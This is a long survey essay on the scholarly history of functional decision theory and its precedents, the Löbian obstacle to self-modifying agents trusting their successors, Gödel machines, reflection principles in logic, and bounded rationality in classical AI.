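Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in whose version the subject learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Gibbard and Harper's article many times, so they made this slip despite knowing the source.

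### What the referee said about the literature

The referee was the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he says he recommended major revisions to the functional decision theory paper, and the editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round. He judged it by four standards: it should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and argue coherently. He thought it met only the first, but granting that it makes a significant point means he was not making the strong charge that it contains nothing new.

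His complaint about precedents takes three sentences. He found FDT very similar to two earlier theories, one from Justin Fisher's paper "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the other from David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Cases like blackmail motivated both, and the paper mentioned neither. The 2017 preprint bears him out on those two works. It does list six sources of "ideas reminiscent of FDT", among them Meacham, Drescher, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and an article that Gauthier published in 1994. (Schwarz quotes a sentence about "fair" problems that the preprint words differently, so he probably refereed another version.)

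Schwarz also found the paper's criticism of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". The paper faulted EDT over medical cases like the one about smoking, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. The preprint partly concedes the point. It calls the smoking problem badly confused, advises philosophers to drop it, and relies instead on a case in which a truthful predictor writes to a homeowner who may have termites. The letter says that the predictor has sent it only if either the house is sound and the owner will pay $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying would not affect whether the house has termites. Even if the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT are unoriginal, FDT itself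 could still be new.

The most technical complaint concerns how the agent is to suppose that its function returns a different output. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so all but one of the suppositions the agent compares are mathematically false. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossible*. Mathematicians make them in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime, but anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons the same way, "if FDT returned 'both', the large box would be empty" and "if FDT returned 'both', the large box would be full" are both true. Schwarz added that an agent no longer has probabilities in the ordinary sense if it supposes something arithmetically false while keeping its confidence in basic arithmetic. This threatens the paper's claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected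 utility from conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT as well as to CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted that the lack of an account was FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula takes the graph of dependencies as given. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This comparison is weak support, because a mathematician considering an open conjecture doesn't yet know whether it is true, whereas FDT needs suppositions that remain usable even when the agent knows they are false.

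### Schwarz's objections to the theory itself

Schwarz kept these complaints separate from his reasons for thinking FDT is wrong, which don't depend on how well it cites earlier work. In his example Blackmail, a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane because the person has already been threatened, but he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

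The case is a problem for FDT only if the blackmailer very rarely threatens people who would refuse to pay. Suppose that exposure costs $1,000,000, that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and that it threatens people who would refuse only by mistake, with probability e. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in a million. When a commenter pointed out that FDT will pay a small enough demand, Schwarz agreed but replied that the problem returns if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

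Schwarz also disputed the claim that FDT's followers do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT lose less. FDT's followers do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive. He allowed that this comparison may be the one that matters to an engineer designing an agent.

His other case, Procreation, does not depend on that choice. Someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but would rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, they would probably never have been born, so under FDT they have children and end up worse off than a follower of CDT, who remains childless. Commenters objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same, since his own existence did not depend on it in the same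 way. Schwarz answered that the person only needs reason to believe that it was the same.

### What the earlier theories evaluate

Gauthier evaluates dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement*, a *straightforward maximizer* always picks the act with the best payoff, while a *constrained maximizer* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Suppose that people meet in pairs. Mutual cooperation pays each 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and a straightforward maximizer fools one of them with probability q. The expected payoffs are:

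constrained: 1 + ½p − ½q

straightforward: 1 + q

The constrained disposition is better if p is more than three times q. Gauthier's criterion, which Greene quotes, is that a disposition is rational if the choices it leads to can be expected to yield at least as much utility as those of any alternative. Acting on a rational disposition is then rational too, even when the act itself lowers the agent's utility.

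This criterion compares the same $990,010 and $11,000 in the transparent boxes case and favours the same policy as FDT. It also favours refusing to pay blackmail. Schwarz is therefore right that the resemblance is close in the cases that motivate FDT. But Gauthier's dispositions benefit the agent because other people can detect them. If an agent's double sits in a sealed room and cannot detect anything, the agent's disposition has no effect on what the double does, so Gauthier's argument gives no reason to cooperate. FDT recommends cooperation because the agent and the double run the same function. The theories also differ in Procreation. A person's own disposition could not have influenced their father, so Gauthier's criterion lets them stay childless. Schwarz observes that FDT considers more than the consequences of the agent's own dispositions, and this is how it differs from the two theories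 he says it resembles.

The 1994 Gauthier article that Yudkowsky and Soares cited is further from FDT than the book they left out. FDT recommends taking one box in the transparent Newcomb problem and refusing blackmail even after the threat has arrived. The article's test compares carrying out an intention with never having formed it. Taking one box passes because the agent gets a million dollars instead of a thousand. Refusing blackmail after the threat has arrived fails because an agent that had never intended to refuse would have lost only the payment.

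Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's formulation and defend the result against CDT. Fisher's theory also judges a choice by the disposition behind it, so it shares most of the agreement between Gauthier's theory and FDT. Fisher's paper circulated as a manuscript, so omitting it from a bibliography is easier to excuse than omitting *Morals by Agreement*, one of the best-known books on rational cooperation.

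Spohn comes closest to FDT's formal method. In "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" (2012), he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box in the original Newcomb's problem. His agent uses a model that includes its own *decision situation*, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause its act. The decision situation is a common cause of the act and the prediction, much like the decision function in FDT's graph. Spohn recommends drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle for similar reasons. His arrows are all causal, however, so his graph would show no common cause for two people who had come to think alike by pure chance. Yudkowsky and Soares cited him. His article came out after Dai's first post and Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, so it cannot have anticipated either.

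The idea that identical reasoning links choices without any causal connection also predates FDT. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty people to play a prisoner's dilemma, each making a single choice without consulting the rest. If all cooperated, each would earn $57, and if all defected, each would earn $19. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning determines an answer, all twenty will reach it, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. He called this *superrationality*. Fourteen of the twenty defected. Yudkowsky and Soares give a nearly identical argument about ten agents who each pay $1,000 to vote and win $1,000,000 only if all ten do. The two arguments reach the same verdict whenever the players are alike, but Hofstadter's principle does not tell an agent what to do about a blackmailer or a predictor,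 whose position differs from its own.

In March 2019 a reader of Schwarz's post pointed out another precedent, a 1991 article in *Mind* by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie considered someone with a perfect double. If this person kills a bird with a stone, that ensures that the double kills one too, but doesn't cause it. Leslie called this relation *quasi-causation* and applied it to Newcomb's problem. It is very close to subjunctive dependence, and FDT's example of calculators on different sides of the universe makes much the same point. Leslie's agent evaluates its act together with whatever the act ensures, whereas FDT's agent evaluates the output of a function. The difference matters when one process copies only part of another, or runs the same function on a different input. The FDT preprint cites neither Leslie nor Hofstadter.

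FDT is therefore best classed as a new combination of old ideas. Gauthier had already refused to judge acts one at a time, Spohn had drawn a graph in which act and prediction share a common source, and Hofstadter and Leslie had described the link between similar minds. None of them had a rule that varies the output of an abstract function and follows the effects through every system that computes the function, whatever that system's causal history. Most of that rule was already in work by Dai and Yudkowsky, so it originated in agent foundations some years before the 2017 paper. The rule is FDT's most original component, but it is also the least finished because it depends on counterpossible suppositions.

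### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

The theory did eventually appear in a journal. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it at a philosophy workshop in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version under the same title (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Ben Levinstein is an academic decision theorist. The title refers to a case of Gibbard and Harper's in which Death, a perfect predictor, has arranged to meet the agent tomorrow in whichever city the agent will be in. An agent following CDT wants to flee to Aleppo if it expects to stay in Damascus, and wants to stay if it expects to flee.

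The paper adds a case of its own, which partly answers the complaint about unoriginal criticism. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus. In either city, dying is worth 0 and escaping Death is worth 1,000. On Olympus, dying is worth 500, because the agent gets to talk to the gods, and surviving is worth −1. If Death's location is held fixed, each city is better than Olympus wherever he is, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the agent gets 0 in either city and 500 on the mountain. Both EDT and FDT therefore recommend climbing.

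The accepted paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, cites nearly the same earlier theories as the rejected FDT preprint, though its workshop version lists 23 works and the preprint 47. Both versions name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier's 1994 article as related ideas, and both omit Fisher, *Morals by Agreement*, Hofstadter and Leslie. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* still credits Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in its introduction. It also acknowledges that FDT needs a theory of counterpossible reasoning, but leaves the subject for another occasion. Neither the missing references nor the missing theory was enough to keep FDT out of a leading journal. This fits Schwarz's remark that the editors had rejected the earlier paper mainly because it was not clear or accurate enough.

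The manuscript calls FDT "a genuinely new theory" because its verdicts differ from those of both CDT and EDT. But Gauthier's constrained maximizer also differs from both, so this does not show that FDT is new. Showing that would have required comparing FDT with the theories it resembles, as Schwarz had asked.

### Later academic work

Greene makes part of that comparison by placing Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham in a family of "success-first" theories, which tie rationality to how well an agent fares. He explains the dispute over Newcomb's problem as a choice between two experiments. In the first, the experimenter varies only the act and holds the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. In the second, the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory, and agents who take one box end up richer. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper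 (2020) ran something like the second experiment on a computer, with followers of FDT competing against followers of other theories, and argued that FDT's advantage extends to standard problems in game theory.

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek addresses the problem of counterpossibles in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can mean a particular function, which could not have returned a different output, or whichever function the agent has, which could have been a different one. Similarly, the number of planets could have been nine, even though eight could not have been nine. An agent that is unsure which algorithm it runs can use the second reading, and its suppositions are then ordinary ones about how things might have been. Schwarz had suggested something similar. Kocurek thinks that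 this approach covers most human beings, and that FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus.

The easier reading, however, makes FDT less distinctive. If the agent supposes only that it had a different algorithm, logic does not require that a causally isolated double had a different one too. FDT then no longer guarantees cooperation with the double and becomes more like Gauthier's and Fisher's theories. The stricter reading still matters for an AI that can inspect its own source code and is certain which algorithm it runs. For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating a counterpossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, and shows how the agent's probabilities can then still obey the standard axioms. He does not say which changes of meaning are reasonable to consider, and until someone does, FDT's formula lacks a general method for filling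 in its graph.

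## Agents that trust their successors, the Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds another agent to take over its work, has to approve decisions it cannot check one by one. If it could work out everything its successor would do, it would not need the successor. In its agenda, MIRI called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about characters far cleverer than himself.

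Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Agents *tile* if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which in turn approve similar agents. The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, says that two MIRI workshops refined the research, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. The work has two possible precedents. Logicians had, since the 1930s, studied formal systems that justify trust in other systems, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a machine that rewrites itself based on proofs.

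### What the parent has to prove

Suppose an agent, the parent, reasons in a formal system T. T might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, or ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. The parent has a goal G and takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b → G, meaning that if it takes action b, G is achieved. The notation □P means "T proves P". Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so □P is a statement about numbers that T can express.

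The parent now considers building a successor with the same system, goal and rule. It would reason as follows:

1. The successor's program shows that it will do an act b only if □(b → G).
2. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will bring about G.
4. The successor will do something, so building it brings about G.

T can prove the first step from the successor's code. The second step requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every act b the successor might choose. Someone who believes that T's theorems are true will find this obvious, but T usually cannot prove it.

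The second step matters because the parent has to give its approval in advance. If the successor showed it a particular proof, the parent could check it. The mathematician Nik Weaver pointed out that even this is odd in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013). He describes a machine whose assistant reasons flawlessly in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine still has to check the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out.

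The problem also arises without Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's strict rule. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave their agent a safe default action and a "suggester" that it does not fully trust. The agent departs from the default only if the suggester supplies another action and a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor with the same design, the agent again needs to know that what the successor proves is true.

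### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system containing basic arithmetic can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it can already prove the statement:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T also proves □A. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. And T proves □A → □□A. It also uses a self-referential sentence L, for which T proves

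L ↔ (□L → P)

In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that T proves □P → P. Reasoning inside T:

1. Suppose □L. By the definition of L, it follows that □(□L → P).
2. From □L it also follows that □□L. Combining the two gives □P.
3. By the assumption, □P gives P. So T has proved □L → P.
4. This is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. Step 3 then gives P.

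If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Similarly, if T proved, for every act b, that b → G holds if T proves it, then T would prove b → G for every b, and the parent could justify any act.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe the *procrastination paradox*, a failure that can be explained without formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can safely do nothing today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. An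 agent that reasons in ZFC cannot trust its later self like this, so it presses the button. Any way around Löb's theorem must therefore avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is a chain of systems of decreasing strength. Let T₀, the weakest, be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because each system has such axioms only about weaker systems.

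| Generation | Reasons in | Accepts the proofs of | Can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ | A child that reasons in T₁ |
| Child | T₁ | T₀ | A grandchild that reasons in T₀ |
| Grandchild | T₀ | No system as strong as T₀ | No further agent of this kind |

The drawback is that an agent can rewrite itself only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that starts from T₇ can do so seven times. Each generation is also weaker than the last. For instance, the parent can prove that T₁ is consistent but the child cannot, so the child cannot do anything whose justification depends on that fact. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the shortening of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that wear down as cells divide.

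Benya Fallenstein showed in 2013 that a chain can also go on for ever if the agents trust each other only about claims of a certain form. Each claim is that some condition holds at every time t, where a computation can check the condition for any particular t. One such condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". To trust a system about such claims, an agent needs to know only that the system is consistent. If the system proved a false claim, the condition would fail at some particular t, and the system could also prove that failure by computation, contradicting itself. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of true theories, each of which proves the next one consistent.

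Löb's theorem still limits what the agents can prove about such a chain. Suppose that a base theory contained in every member could prove the general claim "each theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent". Let A be the statement that all the theories are inconsistent. If the base theory proved A, every theory would prove the next one both consistent and inconsistent, so all of them would be inconsistent and A would be true. This argument can be formalized in the base theory, which therefore proves □A → A and, by Löb's theorem, A itself. Every theory in the sequence is then inconsistent. In a chain of consistent theories, an agent can therefore approve its own successor but cannot prove from the base theory that every agent in the chain can do the same.

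In *parametric polymorphism*, another of Fallenstein's ideas, all generations use the same formal system. The system contains a symbol K for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom scheme by which, if K is above zero and the system proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1) is true. An agent does only what it can prove to be safe for the next K steps. Suppose a parent agent wants to hand over to a successor after one safe step. The successor will do only what it has proved safe for K steps, so the parent can conclude that the successor's action is safe for K − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives the K safe steps that the rule requires.

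Every theorem of the system is true, whatever number K stands for. The proof is by induction. When K is 0, the axioms are trivially true, and if all the theorems are true when K is n, the axioms are true when K is n + 1. But for any particular value of K, the guarantee covers only K steps, and the agent cannot infer "safe for ever" from "safe for K steps". The scheme also doesn't work for a goal with no deadline, such as getting the button pressed eventually.

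*Probabilistic reflection* replaces proofs with probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved in 2013 that one can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those very probabilities, in such a way that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

A sentence can assert that its own probability is below 1. If its probability were below 1, the principle would give that claim probability 1. But that claim is the sentence itself, so its probability must be 1. The assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the false claim that the sentence's probability is below 1, but also to the claims that it is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on, so the error is smaller than any positive margin. However, the proof gives no way to compute the probabilities, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in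 almost the same form as it affects proof-based ones.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described an agent that rewrites itself on the basis of proofs. The machine starts with a problem-solving program, which may be any conventional learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The machine can change any part of its software, including the searcher.

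The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs. It gives each program w a probability P(w) in advance, and in phase i it runs every program with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/8 first gets a turn in phase 3, for one step, and has 128 steps by phase 10. The searcher is looking for a replacement program together with a proof of a *target theorem*:

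utility of switching to the replacement at time t > utility of not switching at time t

When it finds one, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything.

Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The value of not switching already includes every better replacement that the machine would find by continuing to search, so it will not settle for a small improvement and miss a larger one. *AI reflection problem*, an early LessWrong discussion, worked through the same point. The theorem needs more than consistency, however. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves something false, and a machine with false axioms could prove a false target theorem.

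Löb's theorem also bears on the assumption about the axioms, which Schmidhuber made from outside the machine and which the machine cannot prove. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites will not be destructive because a proof of the target theorem already covers all later rewrites that depend on the present one. But if the replacement will also rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs is a good idea, which is the second step of the parent's argument.

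Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the obstacle does apply to Gödel machines, and they found a second difficulty. The machine has to compare switching with continuing as it is, but it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it might later "prove" a target theorem for some replacement that happens to be the best possible program. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching now is strictly better.

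This doesn't rule out every rewrite. Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which the best action is always to press a lever. Suppose each press earns one unit of reward and the machine can never earn more than one per time step. If it switches now to a program that only presses the lever, it gets the maximum. If it searches for even one more step, it loses a unit that no later rewrite can recover. The machine can prove this without trusting anyone's proofs. More interesting rewrites are harder to justify. Schmidhuber expected that the machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But a faster searcher makes the machine act on its proofs sooner, which is an advantage only if acting on them is good. Löb's theorem therefore blocks the most natural justification for such improvements, though it doesn't rule out others.

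Schmidhuber did discuss Gödel's limits on proof. A Gödel machine ignores improvements whose value it cannot prove, but he thought this should not worry anyone because humans cannot do much without a proof either. His reply is weakest when the machine has to decide whether to trust a successor. A person who accepts the axioms has a good reason to think a successor using them will prove only truths. The machine cannot use that reason because Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that whatever its axioms prove is true.

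Schmidhuber later took a different approach with Bas Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson. Their "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" (2016) proposes systems that make many small changes and test them against experience, and treats proof-theoretic questions as a distraction. This drops the requirement for proof rather than showing how a machine could meet it. Other computer scientists still want proofs. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying systems should accept only modifications that carry proofs, and that progress in program verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an unchanging checker from testing each modification for a fixed property, but it becomes a barrier when the system tries to replace the checker.

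MIRI's researchers did not reinvent the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares cite Schmidhuber, describe their own architecture as very similar to his, and use it to find a limit he had not discussed.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

The descending chain has a much older counterpart. Alan Turing's doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", started from Gödel's discovery that a consistent system T₀ cannot prove its own consistency. Turing added the statement that T₀ is consistent as an axiom to get T₁, did the same to T₁ to get T₂, and so on. The system T_ω combines all the finite stages, and the process then continues with T_ω₊₁ and through the *ordinals*, numbers that continue the counting past infinity.

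Solomon Feferman extended this work in "Transfinite Recursive Progressions of Axiomatic Theories" (1962). Besides consistency statements, Feferman considered adding *reflection principles*, which say that what a system proves is true. The strongest of those principles, uniform reflection, says of every formula φ that

for all n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)

Fallenstein and Soares use exactly this scheme to get from each system in their chain to the next stronger one. Their T₀ to T₇ are the first eight stages of a Feferman-style progression, and their agents move down the progression instead of up. By the yardstick for these cases, the finite chain is an old mathematical object with a new use.

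A chain of successors that descends from an infinite stage must still end. An agent that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor in any Tₙ, so it can allow a million further generations, or a billion. But it must choose some finite n, and each later successor must then reason in a lower stage than the one before. Starting higher than T_ω only postpones the end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Fallenstein's chain can be endless because it does not descend through the stages of such a progression.

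Turing and Feferman wanted to know how many truths one can prove by moving to later stages. Turing showed that every true statement of the form "all numbers have property R", where a computation can check R for any given number, has a proof at some version of stage ω + 1. Feferman showed that uniform reflection extends this to all truths of arithmetic, though the proofs may require much higher stages. These results have limited use because an infinite ordinal has many possible descriptions. In Turing's proof, the choice of description depends on whether the statement is true, so someone who does not already know the answer cannot pick the right one.

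Later logicians came closer to MIRI's question. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to a weak system of arithmetic gives a system exactly as strong as PA, so a reflection principle can replace induction. In "Reflecting on Incompleteness" (1991), Feferman asked which further statements someone ought to accept if they have accepted a given system. That person is in much the same position as a designer who believes the parent's axioms. But these logicians did not ask how a system could justify handing over to another of the same strength, and their work does not contain the procrastination paradox or parametric polymorphism.

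Both sides' reference lists have gaps. Fallenstein and Soares cite 13 works, the oldest by Löb and none by Turing or Feferman. Schmidhuber's 63 references include Gödel, Cantor and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but not Löb or Feferman. Weaver cites Feferman's 1962 paper and thanks the participants of a MIRI workshop in December 2013, so a pointer to the older literature was available in MIRI's own circle five months before Fallenstein and Soares's paper, which does not cite Weaver either.

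The missing references probably delayed the work very little. Fallenstein and Soares define the finite chain in a paragraph, call it unsatisfactory and move on. Feferman's paper would have given them a name for their axioms and a body of theorems about them, but no way for a system to trust another system of equal strength.

### Weaver's and Artemov's answers

Weaver proposed changing what the agent must prove before it acts. The proposal adds a predicate, "is assertible", which applies to sentences that someone would have a perfect rational justification for asserting. Weaver allows the inference from A to "A is assertible" but leaves out the reverse inference as an axiom, because adopting that axiom would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including any that relied on the axiom itself. The logic also omits the rule that every statement is either true or false.

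With these restrictions, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if a sentence A would permit an act, "A is assertible" permits it too. A machine whose assistant reports a proof of A can now act without rechecking the proof. The restrictions also prevent the obvious paradox. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is refutable, but no contradiction follows.

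The self-endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unsound systems can endorse themselves too. If the underlying arithmetic is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", Weaver's extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and an agent using it could justify any act. Weaver's guarantee that the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible assumes that the original axioms are true. The agent's designers have to make that assumption, as the Gödel machine's designers do.

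Weaver also found it much harder to let a second agent act than to let it report theorems. For this case the proposal adds an infinite decreasing sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …. The first agent must show that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."), the second agent κ₂ times over, and so on. Each agent can then approve the next, and all use the same system. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the constants cannot all stand for definite values. Weaver conceded that this solution is nonstandard, like the two in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and doubted that the problem in its present form has a standard solution.

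"The Provability of Consistency" (2019), by the logician Sergei Artemov, questions whether Gödel's theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency. Artemov distinguishes the single statement "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" from the series "0 does not code such a proof", "1 does not code such a proof", and so on. PA cannot prove the single statement if it is consistent. But it can prove the series in the sense that a procedure produces a PA proof of each member, and PA proves that the procedure always works. Artemov argues that mathematicians routinely prove series of claims this way, and that proving this series is a legitimate proof of consistency.

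Part of this was already in Feferman's paper, and Weaver repeats the argument. If a number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the system can verify this by computation. If g does code such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, the system proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The system itself can carry out this reasoning, even if it is inconsistent. Artemov's procedure is more informative, because it examines the formulas in a given proof and shows that each of them is true.

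Neither version solves the parent's problem. The parent needs one general statement before its successor has proved anything, and a procedure that approves each proof as it arrives doesn't provide one. Weaver used Feferman's argument to show that no consistent system of the relevant kind can always infer "every instance is true" from "every instance is provable in the system". If it could, it would prove its own consistency as a single statement.

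### Tiling without proofs

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues took up that problem for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent only needs to expect its successor to choose at least as well as it would itself, so it doesn't have to prove that everything the successor believes is true.

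Imagine that the walker with the umbrella can leave the decision to a friend who has the same prior and the same tastes but has also read the barometer. Deciding alone, the walker can expect a utility of 8. The friend's choice is worth 8.78, so the walker should hand over the decision, even though there is a 6 per cent chance that the friend will leave the umbrella at home and get soaked. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, free evidence never lowers expected utility:

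Σ P(x) × (best EU given x) ≥ best EU without knowing x

Here x is what the successor will observe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a related principle in 1984, also called "reflection": if you learn that your later self will give a statement probability r, you should give it probability r now. So the simplest case of probabilistic trust also has academic precedents.

Good's result assumes that the later agent's way of choosing does not itself affect what happens, but in counterfactual mugging it does. Before the coin toss, an agent would not approve a successor that will update on the toss and refuse to pay, even if the successor has the same prior and utility function. This is why tiling results need a decision theory as well as a theory of belief, and why Demski and colleagues study versions of UDT. In 2026 Demski was planning a further theorem and wanted to understand agents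 whose basic concepts change from one version to the next. Demski thought that assuming a prior has serious drawbacks for such agents.

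## Bounded rationality in classical AI and in agent foundations

An agent that follows UDT compares every possible policy before it acts, which no real computer could do. *Bounded rationality* is the study of how agents with limited time, memory and computing power make decisions, or should make them. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists had worked on it for about sixty years when MIRI published its agenda.

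### From satisficing to the value of a computation

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people and firms do not maximize expected utility, because they cannot do the calculations. Instead they *satisfice*, meaning they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it, as a homeowner might accept the first offer above $300,000. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) granted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this describes many real decision-makers well. Researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they had not asked whether an agent with a different design would do better.

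In 1971 I. J. Good, the statistician who had proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, turned to thinking that is not free. An agent has *type II rationality* if it maximizes expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Good's example was a chess program, which uses up time on its clock with every position it examines. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, and then Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed this idea into *metareasoning*, in which a program reasons about which computations to carry out. Since a computation helps only if it changes what the agent does, its value is

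(expected utility of the act chosen after computing) − (expected utility of the act chosen now) − (cost of the time)

Suppose a navigation program is about to recommend route A, which takes 30 minutes, over route B, which it roughly estimates at 34 minutes. A detailed simulation would give B's exact time, and the program assigns probability 0.25 to 22 minutes and 0.75 to 38 minutes. It would switch to B only if the result was 22, so the expected journey after simulating is 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 30 = 28 minutes. That saves two minutes, so the simulation is worth running only if the driver waits less than two minutes for it. If B were sure to take between 31 and 37 minutes, simulating it would be useless however fast the simulation ran, because the program would recommend A regardless.

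One difficulty with this approach is that metareasoning takes time too. If the program spent another minute working out that the simulation was worthwhile, it would lose the whole gain. Russell and Subramanian pointed out that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem, so practical systems used rough approximations that nobody could show to be optimal.

The other difficulty concerns the probability of 0.25. The simulation is a deterministic calculation from data the program already has, so by the laws of probability its result should have probability 1 or 0. Russell and Wefald recognized this in 1991, writing that such time-limited estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". Andrew Critch and David Krueger quoted the remark in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and complained that later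 theorists had still assigned ordinary probabilities to unfinished computations. MIRI made this difficulty one of its main problems.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian dealt with the cost of metareasoning by optimizing over programs instead of acts or computations. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a range of environments with a probability for each. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the expected utility of what happens in the world when M runs l. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program is

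l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

In words, no other program for that machine has a higher expected utility in those environments. The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose every game on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

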